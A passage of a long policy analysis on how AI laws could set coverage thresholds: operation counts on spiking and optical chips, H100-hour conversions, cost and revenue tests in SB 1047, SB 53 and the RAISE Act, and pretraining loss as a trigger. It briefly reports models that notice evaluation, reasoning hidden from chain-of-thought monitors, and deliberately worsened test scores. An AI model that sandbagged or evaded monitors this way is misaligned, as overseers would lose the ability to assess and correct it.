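Only the nominal total is hardware-neutral here. Ordinary chips usually perform multiplications by zero too, so training the same network on them would take all 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the law counted only operations actually performed, moving to a spiking chip would exempt the model without making it any less capable. The nominal total has a weakness too, since it rises with the number of steps used to process each input, and spiking networks often take several. At ten steps per token, both totals would be ten times higher.

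The usual practice on ordinary chips is closer to counting the number of operations actually executed, because the formula includes only the parameters in use. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token through only a few of its parts. If it used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would be ten times higher under a law that counted all of them.

A legislature could count every connection that a network's design does not rule out in advance. For a mixture of experts, this would usually mean counting only the parameters each token uses, because the design fixes that number and the developer can work out the total before training. All of a spiking network's connections would count, because the active share depends on the data and nobody knows it exactly until the network runs. This rule would sometimes cover a weak model. That is tolerable in the EU, where a provider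 can rebut the presumption, but the American state laws do not allow this.

Executed operations are also hard to define. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a type of network that restricts most of its parameters to two values so that a chip can replace most multiplications with additions. They recommend counting the operations the network performs, and suggest that the factor of six in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total would drop from 3.6 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^23, far below every threshold.

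But the 0.16 comes from dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy used for arithmetic. BitNet still performs an addition for each parameter, so its operation count falls by much less than its energy use. Erben and colleagues also describe the new formula as an estimate for running the model, whereas the thresholds concern training. Because their figure converts energy savings into a lower operation count, a developer who adopted it could fall below the EU's threshold without having done 38 times less arithmetic.

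A sparse machine would also weaken the cross-check between the design-based and chip-based totals. On ordinary chips the two totals usually agree within a factor of two, but on a spiking machine a 50-fold gap might be normal.

Structural counts have no clear meaning for a system that learns continuously, because the figures in the formula can keep changing. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined "neural computers" by their ability to change both the weights and the number of their connections in response to earlier data, so even the parameter count can change during use.

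A legislature could count every operation since the machine was switched on, but it would then have to decide what counts as one model. By the usual formula, a machine with 10^12 connections that learns from 100 million tokens a day performs 6 × 10^20 training operations a day, so it would need more than 450 years to reach 10^26. If 10,000 such machines shared everything they learned, they would reach it together in 17 days, but if they learned separately, each would presumably be its own model and none would be covered for centuries.

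### Hours on a reference chip

AI companies already run several kinds of chip, so calculating a single total requires converting between them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to verify how much of a company's computing goes into making its models more capable. The company would log the chip type and hours for every job, convert the hours into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents", and publish the conversion ratios for an outside auditor to check. The method was designed to show how a company divides its computing, but a law could set its threshold in the same unit.

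At 40 per cent of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so California's threshold would be about 70 million H100-hours. An hour on the older A100 would count as 0.32 H100-hours. For chips like these, counting H100-hours is equivalent to counting operations. The European Commission already lets developers who use several types of chip average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

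The conversion becomes both useful and difficult when a machine has no peak speed in FLOP. The regulator then has to run the same task on that machine and a reference machine and compare the results. IBM's NorthPole and the H100 have run the same language model, but NorthPole's advantage was far larger in energy use than in time, so the comparison doesn't give one obvious ratio. It also can't be used to convert training hours, because both chips were running a model that was already trained.

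Until recently, neuromorphic chips lacked even shared benchmark tasks. Kashif and colleagues describe how each group chose tests that suited its own chip and reported the results in its own units, such as connection operations per second, spikes per neuron or joules per answer. NeuroBench, which a group of universities and companies proposed in 2023, provides shared tasks and a standard way to report speed and energy. The tasks include recognising handwritten digits and hand gestures, which are very different from training a language model. Intel's Loihi 2 uses thousands of times less energy than a graphics chip to recognise a digit, but it would make no sense to apply that ratio to a frontier training run.

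A training task would be a suitable benchmark. The regulator could time the new machine and an H100 as each trained a network to the same error, then use the ratio of the times to convert the new machine's hours into H100-hours. This would capture some of the extra capability that the new machine gets from each operation, which the other versions miss. But the regulator would have to measure performance, whereas the original threshold required only a count. The conversion also would not account for price, so a small laboratory with a cheap enough machine could still reach 70 million H100-hours.

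The choice of task could decide the result. A dense network, in which every connection is active, suits the H100 and would make a spiking chip look slow, while a sparse network would favor the spiking chip. Chipmakers usually want their products to look fast, but a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would want its machine to look slow and would argue for the dense task. Some machines may be unable to run that task at all, so no ratio could be published for them.

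## Can a money threshold replace the operation count?

A legislature could set its threshold in dollars, based on either the cost of a training run or the size of the developer. This would avoid conversion rates between machines, because every machine costs money to run, even if no one can count its operations. American lawmakers have tried both kinds of threshold, though mostly alongside a FLOP count.

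### The cost clauses in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

The best-known cost test was in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill's duties applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Developers had to estimate the cost from the average price of renting cloud chips when training began, not from what they actually paid, and any reasonable estimate stood. For anyone fine-tuning such a model, the thresholds were lower, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

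A model had to meet both conditions, so the cost test could only narrow the law's coverage. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that legislators added the test because critics had objected that falling compute prices would push a growing number of ordinary models over 10^26 operations.

The clause did not cover powerful models that are cheap to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation count by regulation, but the statute fixed the $100 million threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. A dangerous model trained for $30 million would still have been exempt, however low the agency set the operation count.

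New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, had a similar test. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, and its duties applied to developers who had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Only this clause let a model qualify by cost without meeting an operation count of its own. The version the governor signed in March 2026 replaced the $100 million test with California's newer one, which uses the developer's revenue. American bills commonly pair an operation count with a money threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

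### Which dollars count

With a money threshold, the law must still define which spending counts toward a model, even though a dollar seems a simpler unit than an operation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose general rules for this in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, and these are mostly broader than SB 1047's.

| Decision | SB 1047 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
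| Price of computing | Average cloud price when training starts | What the developer spends, with reasonable estimates where records fall short |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | No explicit rule | Count them |
| Data | Only the computing counts | Count the cost of making and curating it |
| Teacher models used in distillation | No explicit rule | Count them, unless they were free and open to everyone |
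| Salaries | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Later training | Separate $10 million test for fine-tuning | Count it as part of development |
| Work that only reduces risk | No explicit rule | Leave it out |
| Changes over time | Yearly adjustment to California consumer prices | Regular review, perhaps every three or six months |

These choices can change a total enormously. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that V3 had learned from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, and that the figure excluded the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek had not published. The $6 million figure could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what it took to make V3.

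Failed runs cause a similar dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out repeated computation and abandoned branches of a project. Casper and colleagues would count both, because developers often train several versions and keep the best one. If only the cost of that version counts, a developer could spend $300 million on five versions at $60 million each and stay below a $100 million threshold. Counting everything is difficult too, because a company's research feeds into many models and someone has to divide the cost among them. Casper and colleagues accept that some of these cases will stay ambiguous.

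Data matters to a money threshold because developers can produce it by paying for either human work or computing. Experts who write practice problems by hand are expensive but use almost no computing, whereas a model can generate problems for less money but uses a lot of computing. SB 1047 counted only the cost of computing, so $50 million paid to human experts would have added nothing to the total.

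Excluding spending on work that only reduces risk is meant to avoid discouraging that work. If safety tests counted, a developer that had spent $95 million could stay below the threshold by cancelling $10 million of planned tests. But risk-reducing work is hard to separate from other work, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exclusion in a report that an auditor can check.

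### A worked example

Take a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, and rents for $2 an hour. For a model trained with 10^26 operations:

chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69.4 million

cost = 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

At that price, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have met SB 1047's cost test. But Heim and Koessler estimated that the same amount of computing would cost $70 million, which would have exempted the model. The run would reach the cost threshold at $1.44 an hour. A developer who put the average cloud price at $1.40 would calculate a cost of $97 million and be exempt, while another who put it at $1.50 would calculate $104 million for an identical run. Both prices might be reasonable, because the bill's definition did not specify whether the average should include older chips or long-term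 contracts.

If a new machine could do equivalent training at a twentieth of the price, an equally capable model would cost about $7 million to train, well below the $100 million threshold. Its developer could do 14 times as much training, the equivalent of 1.4 × 10^27 operations on ordinary chips, before reaching the threshold.

A money threshold is a real improvement on the FLOP count because it can be applied to a machine that performs no countable operations. But it still depends on the price of hardware. Hardware that is good enough to worry a regulator will probably also be cheap for what it does, so models that use it could fall below the threshold and be exempt.

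The legislature could lower the threshold to $5 million, which would cover the model trained on the new machine. But at $2 an hour, it would also cover an ordinary training run of 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. Lowering the operation count to cover one unusual machine would likewise bring in smaller ordinary runs.

Ordinary progress has this effect too. Suppose, as before, that a dollar buys twice as many operations every 2.1 years and that better algorithms halve the operations needed every nine months. The cost of reaching a given capability level then falls tenfold in under two years, and the $139 million model would cost less than $100 million to reproduce after about three months. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would usually raise it, when it would need to fall to keep up with the price of computing.

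That drift isn't always a defect. A fixed dollar threshold keeps covering mainly the companies that spend the most, without anyone having to update it, whereas a fixed operation count gradually comes to cover universities and start-ups. A dollar figure keeps working fairly well if lawmakers want to watch the developers of the most advanced models and those models stay expensive to build. It works less well each year if they want to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

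### Machines with no rental price

SB 1047's formula depends on a market price, and a new kind of machine may not have one. If a developer builds an optical computer for its own use, no cloud company will be renting out anything comparable.

The law could instead count what the developer actually spent. For machines the developer owns, that means spreading the purchase price over their working life, which can give a very different figure from the rental price. A $30,000 chip that runs around the clock for four years costs about 86 cents an hour, before electricity and buildings. At that rate, the chips for the run in the example would cost about $60 million, against $139 million at the rental price. SB 1047 avoided this difference by using market prices whether a company owned its data centre or rented.

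Much of the cost of a machine that a company builds for itself is the cost of inventing it. Suppose a company spent $1 billion on inventing one. If it expects to train ten models on the machine, each model's share is $100 million, but if it expects to train a thousand, each share is $1 million. An auditor can check how much the company spent, but not how many models it expects to train. Casper and colleagues leave hardware purchases out of development costs, which works when a rental price can stand in for them. Without a rental price, there might be little left to count except electricity, and neuromorphic chips are attractive mainly because they use so little of it.

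A regulator could also estimate a fair value, as accountants do for assets that are rarely sold. For example, it could value an hour on the new machine at the cost of doing the same training on H100s. That would put the model in the example back at $139 million and make the test hardware-neutral. But the regulator would need to know how many H100-hours the machine replaces, and a dollar threshold was supposed to make that conversion unnecessary.

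### Revenue

SB 53, the successor to California's SB 1047, considers the size of the company instead of the cost of individual models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The threshold was originally $100 million, which a California State Assembly analysis explained as a way to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. Legislators raised it to $500 million when they narrowed the bill in response to its opponents.

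A frontier developer below the threshold doesn't need a safety framework, but it still has to publish a simpler report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

A revenue test is hardware-neutral in a narrow sense, but it can't work alone because it doesn't distinguish AI developers from other companies. A supermarket chain can easily earn $500 million a year. SB 53 avoids covering supermarkets by applying the revenue test only to companies that have already crossed 10^26 operations, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both thresholds. A company that trained its models on a machine with no countable operations would therefore never become a frontier developer under the law, whatever its revenue.

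Revenue also arrives late. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and spend most of it on training before selling anything. If it then earned $600 million in its first year of sales, it would become a large developer only on 1 January of the next year. A laboratory with an identical model and a rich parent company would count as large from the beginning, because the threshold includes the parent's revenue. The two models would be equally dangerous, though the laboratory with the rich parent may find compliance easier to afford.

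### Research spending and the case for regulating companies

Spending on AI research is a better measure of size for this purpose because it at least concerns AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a trigger that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human, or better, would count. They say the figure is illustrative and that a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

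Versions of this idea have since appeared in policy proposals. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a California bill, introduced on 7 December, that would strengthen SB 53. The bill's heaviest duties, including state-assigned evaluators working inside the company, would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pairs a threshold of $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year with a threshold of at least 10^26 operations for a model.

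Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the law should mainly regulate the AI company as a whole, with its models as only part of what it does. They think frontier AI is much more like finance than like pharmaceuticals. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks and many other financial firms at the company level, because their products change constantly and a safe product can become risky overnight if the firm's controls fail.

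Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal the method behind its next model, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also own one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together, even though the weaker model is below every threshold.

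A company-wide trigger also makes several hard questions about how to classify models irrelevant. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, and the developer then uses that design to train a model below the compute threshold. Under a model-based law, someone has to decide whether the new model is also covered, but a law that covers the whole company makes that decision unnecessary. It also wouldn't matter when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems.

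A money threshold is attractive for new hardware mainly because a developer's spending would probably change little when it switched chips. A large developer that moved its training from H100s to spiking chips would still have much the same payroll. If training became 20 times cheaper, it would probably do more training rather than cut its budget by 95 per cent. The Claude models that took fewer than 10^26 operations would not be a problem either, because the duties could depend on Anthropic's spending instead of each model's operation count.

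A research spending threshold is weaker on legal clarity. SB 53's revenue test uses a figure every company already calculates, but whether spending counts as "frontier AI research" depends on what the research is for. A carmaker might spend $1 billion on self-driving AI and describe it as narrow, even though the underlying model can also hold a conversation. A $1 billion threshold would lead to few such disputes, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Lowering it to $100 million would presumably lead to more.

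Which companies California should cover depends partly on what SB 53 is for. *Trust but Verify*, a November Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, describes the law as a way to produce evidence, since AI companies hold much of the expertise and the state needs to check what they report. That aim gives some support to a company-based trigger, because much of the useful evidence concerns how a company tests and guards all its models. But missing a small company with a new kind of hardware would work against that aim, because regulators would know least about that technology.

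### Small firms, split firms and harmless models

A start-up with the cheap machine from the worked example could train its model for $7 million. If it also employed 100 people at an average of $500,000 each, its total spending would be $57 million, below the ASSURE Act's threshold and far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's. It might have no revenue at all. Every money test discussed so far would miss it, although its model would be as capable as one that costs $139 million to train elsewhere.

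Ball and Ramakrishnan take seriously a version of this objection in which dangerous abilities spread until many models well behind the frontier could help someone build a weapon. They reply that the biggest developers would still pose risks of their own and need their own rules. For the other developers of dangerous models, they suggest a second set of company rules if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are too many. They admit that they don't have a very good answer.

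That reply fits models behind the frontier better than it fits the start-up, which is at the frontier and still small. The start-up's first model would exist before the duties began, possibly with its parameters free to download, and one release could be enough to do the damage. Most such start-ups seem likely to cross the spending line soon afterwards, because investors would rush to fund a company with a twentyfold cost advantage, or a larger company would buy it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording includes planned spending, so the duties could begin as soon as the company had a big enough budget.

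The second objection is that companies will arrange their operations to stay below the $500 million revenue line, a worry that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* attributes to critics. A developer might put its research in one company, its sales in another and its data centres in a third. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law can treat several linked businesses as one employer, and courts sometimes disregard a company that exists only on paper. There are also so few frontier developers that an artificial split would be easy to spot.

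Genuine partnerships are harder to cover. A cloud company might supply a start-up with computing in return for a share of future profits, without controlling the start-up. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, but a partner isn't necessarily an affiliate. Casper and colleagues would treat companies that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, and SB 1047 included groups of people "acting in concert" in its definition of a person. Such wording would cover more of these deals, but it would also lead to arguments over which partners count.

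The opposite complaint is that a company-based rule burdens large firms whose models are harmless. If research spending is the trigger, a company could pass $1 billion while its best model is two years behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition reduces this burden by excluding narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims. The duties can also depend on what the company finds. A developer with nothing dangerous to report would mostly have to explain how it checked, which is a modest expense for a company with a billion-dollar research budget. Company size alone would not justify heavier duties, such as testing every model.

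### What an auditor can check

Companies' finances have been inspected for longer than their use of compute. Companies already total their revenue for tax authorities and investors, and accountants check the books of any listed company. A payment normally appears in both the buyer's and the seller's books, so an auditor can compare them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* calls a test based on spending and compute "self-executing", like tax and securities thresholds, because a company's own lawyers and engineers can tell when it applies. That is plausible for a company far above the threshold, but a company near it would still have to decide how much of an engineer's salary or the cost of a shared data centre to count as frontier research.

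Compute records are less standardized than financial accounts, but a log of chips and hours shows when a training run happened and roughly how big it was. Annual accounts might show that a company spent $400 million on computing, but not whether the money went to training one huge model, training 50 small ones or answering customers' questions. An inspector who wanted to assign costs to a particular model would still need the compute log.

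Cost records and compute records can each fill gaps in the other. If a developer buys answers from another company's model to use as training data, it may not know how many operations produced them, but it has an invoice. Casper and colleagues use a similar example to argue for separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger the duties, so that one still works if the other figure is wrong or fraudulent. They also want developers to file itemised reports that explain each estimate.

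A revenue threshold takes longer to apply than an operation count because revenue for a calendar year is final only after the year ends, while a developer knows the planned size of a training run before it starts. Planned spending fills part of that gap, but it relies on budgets that the company writes and can revise. Outsiders also cannot see a private company's budget. A data centre with 50,000 chips is hard to hide, but a small laboratory with an unusual machine might look like any other small laboratory to its neighbours and the state.

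Spending is probably easier to verify than operations when a developer rents ordinary chips, but the paper trail is weakest when a company designs and builds the machine it trains on. Such a company has no rental invoice, and there is no seller whose books an auditor could check against the company's. Its accounts would show wages, parts and electricity, and the company would decide how much of each to label as AI research. An auditor could confirm that the company spent the money, but would have to rely on its engineers to learn what the machine had done.

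## Could a model's prediction error be the trigger?

A regulator could test the trained model instead of measuring the hardware or its cost. One of the simplest tests is how well the model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. OpenAI and Anthropic published years of these measurements in late 2026, and OpenAI suggested using them to decide when AI companies should hold back. None of the laws described so far uses this measure.

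### From loss to bits per byte

A language model reads a text and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model was certain and right, the loss is 0. If it gave the right token a 20 per cent chance, the loss is about 1.61. Pretraining loss, or cross-entropy, is the average over a long text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

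perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, so the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among five equally likely tokens. Ranking models by loss or by perplexity gives the same order. The "log-perplexity" that OpenAI publishes is the loss.

The calculation needs only a text and the model's probabilities, whether those come from H100s, an optical computer or a spiking chip. *Measuring a Language Model* (skeptic, 2024) explains that the calculation works for any model that predicts the next token, whatever its architecture. Loss therefore avoids all three problems that new hardware causes for a FLOP count. It doesn't require countable operations, it doesn't change with the price of computing, and it will be lower if a machine gets more out of each operation.

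The unit still needs care, because developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.6 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes (a byte is roughly one letter of English). Another has a loss of 2.0, but its tokens average 5 bytes. The first looks better. To compare them, divide by the length of the tokens, and by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, to convert to bits:

bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

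1.6 ÷ (0.693 × 4) ≈ 0.58

2.0 ÷ (0.693 × 5) ≈ 0.58

The models predict equally well. A legal threshold of 1.8 per token would have covered the first and exempted the second.

Within hours of OpenAI's proposal, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on prediction error per token would put Anthropic much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees answered, correctly, that adjusting for this isn't hard, but a statute would have to include the adjustment. It would also have to specify the test text, since computer code is usually easier to predict than a novel.

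### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. The article gives the losses of OpenAI's models on some of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

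*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one. If a legislature chose 0.70 as a threshold because it seemed comfortably distant, frontier models could pass it before the law took effect.

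The size of the speed-up is uncertain. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that it is. The same post raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

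Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, the industry would set the next limit.

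Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own curve. 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's 0.237 and OpenAI's 0.761 therefore don't mean that Claude predicts three times as well.

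Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss for three reasons: it misses what reinforcement learning adds, it is easy to manipulate, and capping it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan agrees, though, that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be. It is also a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because better algorithms now drive most of the progress. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run.

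Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. After training a new frontier model, a company would also wait some days before using it for research into more capable ones.

### From a voluntary limit to a legal trigger

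Both proposals are for voluntary pacing, in which companies agree to slow down. A statutory trigger would only attach duties to the model, and the developer would still be free to train it.

That difference weakens some of Kaplan's objections. A company that reaches a pacing limit may fall months behind a competitor, which gives it a strong reason to make its model's loss look worse or to get its gains from reinforcement learning. A company that crosses a trigger has to write reports and pay for some tests. Most frontier developers already do a version of this, so it would be odd to distort a billion-dollar training programme to avoid it. A smaller company just short of the trigger would be more tempted.

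In other ways a law would be harder to write than an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic could each keep a private test set and still show whether their own losses were falling, but a statute has to apply one test to every company, including those that never volunteered. "Perplexity and other measurements" is good enough for an opening offer between companies, but a legislature would have to specify which measurements to use and what happens when they conflict. Somebody also has to rule on disputes, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki doesn't name anyone. They still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges it, though they prefer other ways of pacing.

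As training gets cheaper, a fixed loss threshold would eventually cover small developers, just as a fixed operation count does. Exempting them would require a separate test.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

The most damaging evidence against a loss trigger comes from OpenAI's own models. Anthropic scored them on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and 机器之心 gives these results:

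| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted o3, the stronger model. No threshold could cover o3 without also covering GPT-4.5, and almost none could without also covering GPT-4o. A threshold also couldn't distinguish between three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025, which all had a loss of 0.279 even though their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

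Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. Tools and longer reasoning don't change the loss either, and Pachocki concedes that it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose about 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and models just short of a loss trigger would keep getting stronger at about half the pace of the frontier. The legislature could cover them by moving the threshold to a higher loss, but that would also cover more weak models.

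So far, loss looks much like the operation count as a trigger, but with different gaps. But loss did reflect the improvement in pretraining during 2026, when backslashN and others were surprised to learn how few operations it had taken to train most Claude models. A regulator tracking only operations would have missed much of that improvement.

The third drawback Kaplan raises is a safety risk. Companies that can't improve pretraining will put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models, which will give any badly designed reward more influence on how the model behaves. Anthropic compared four recent models in an automated audit, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits this is thin evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI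 has the opposite worry, that better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor.

### Choosing the test text

If a legislature publishes the official text so that every developer can check its own model, copies will spread across the internet and get into training data. Models that have memorised passages will predict them almost perfectly. If a tenth of the text leaked this way, a model that would otherwise score 0.58 bits per byte could score about 0.52. This error is unusual for a trigger because it makes the model look more capable than it is, so its developer gets duties it shouldn't have.

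A developer gaming the test to stay exempt would instead aim for a bad score. If the test text is public, it could remove similar material from its training data. Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example: a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some tokens a probability of zero. Subtler methods include changing how quickly the model's parameters settle at the end of training, adding a second training goal, or formatting the training data differently from the test. Kaplan argues that these methods cost a developer almost nothing, since customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, whereas making the finished product worse at programming would be very expensive.

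Keeping the test text secret prevents leaks and makes targeted gaming harder, but developers can't be sure whether the law applies to them until someone else runs the test. The regulator could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a practice text from the same sources. Developers whose models score far from the threshold on the practice text could be confident of the answer, and only those close to it would have to wait for the official result. Ivanov's results were about the same on code, web pages and miscellaneous training text, which suggests the exact mixture of text may not matter much among similar models.

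The regulator would also need to replace secret texts, and a new text might be harder or easier to predict than the last. To keep the threshold consistent, it could run several old models on both texts and adjust for the difference.

### When the result arrives, and for which machines

Developers track loss throughout a training run, so they would know fairly quickly that they had crossed the loss threshold. By then they would have a powerful, half-trained model, perhaps on servers without the protection against theft that the law was meant to require. Developers can forecast the final loss from smaller runs, so a law could impose the first duties when a developer expects to cross the threshold. That forecast depends on experience with the method and the machine, so it would be least reliable for the first large run on a new kind of computer.

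The law must also specify which version of the model to test. Loss usually drops near the end of pretraining, so testing a week earlier can give a higher loss. Testing the finished product would not solve this, because reinforcement learning trains a model to answer questions well and may make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Companies could also blur the line between the two stages, for example by moving some next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan warns. Under a strict definition of pretraining, the official loss would then be measured on a model that was only partly pretrained.

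Some systems have no comparable loss, even on ordinary chips. A model that learns by filling in blanks doesn't produce the probabilities the formula needs, and neither does one that generates a whole passage at once by gradually removing noise. skeptric notes that substitute scores exist for fill-in-the-blank models, but they aren't the same quantity.

Prediction error can be measured directly on some brain-like machines but not others. A spiking chip running an ordinary language model would have a usable loss, but a system that learned by controlling a robot or a computer network, and never predicted text, would have none. One could attach a small text predictor to such a system and measure the predictor's loss, but a high loss might only show that the system had never learned to read. It could still be very good at breaking into networks. A machine that keeps learning would improve while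 reading the test, so the inspector would have to freeze it or restore an earlier copy.

### What an inspector would need

The measurement itself is cheap. Running a 400-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, which is under six hours of an H100's time, or about $11 at the rental price used earlier. (The model wouldn't fit on one chip, so the work would have to be spread over several.)

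Getting access to the model is the hard part. The regulator needs the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely release, and needs to see the full probability the model assigns to each token. Either the regulator has to send its secret text to the company's computers or the company has to send its model to the regulator's, and neither will like doing so. A locked machine at the company that runs the test and then deletes the text might satisfy both. Otherwise, the regulator should not reuse a text once a developer has run it.

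The inspector must also establish that this is the model the company went on to develop, and that nobody has deliberately worsened its score. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the pretraining code and the datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out ability the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant gaming but are less sure what should count as gaming when a company adopts a new training goal for ordinary engineering reasons. A company with a new kind of computer would very likely need a new training goal, and its inspectors would have no earlier models of the same kind for comparison.

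## Can effective compute be defined well enough for a law?

A regulator who has measured a model's loss could estimate how many operations an older, agreed training method would have needed to reach the same loss. That number is the model's effective compute. It rises when a developer uses more compute or finds a better training method, so a threshold in effective compute wouldn't have to fall every time algorithms improved. Heim and Koessler call the measure highly promising, but in 2024 they advised regulators not to use it yet.

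### Reading a model off a reference curve

To calculate a new model's effective compute, an analyst first chooses a reference method, consisting of a fixed network design, training recipe and kind of data. The analyst uses this method to train models of several sizes, tests how well each performs, and fits a curve of performance against compute. The analyst then gives the new model the same test. Its effective compute is the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's result.

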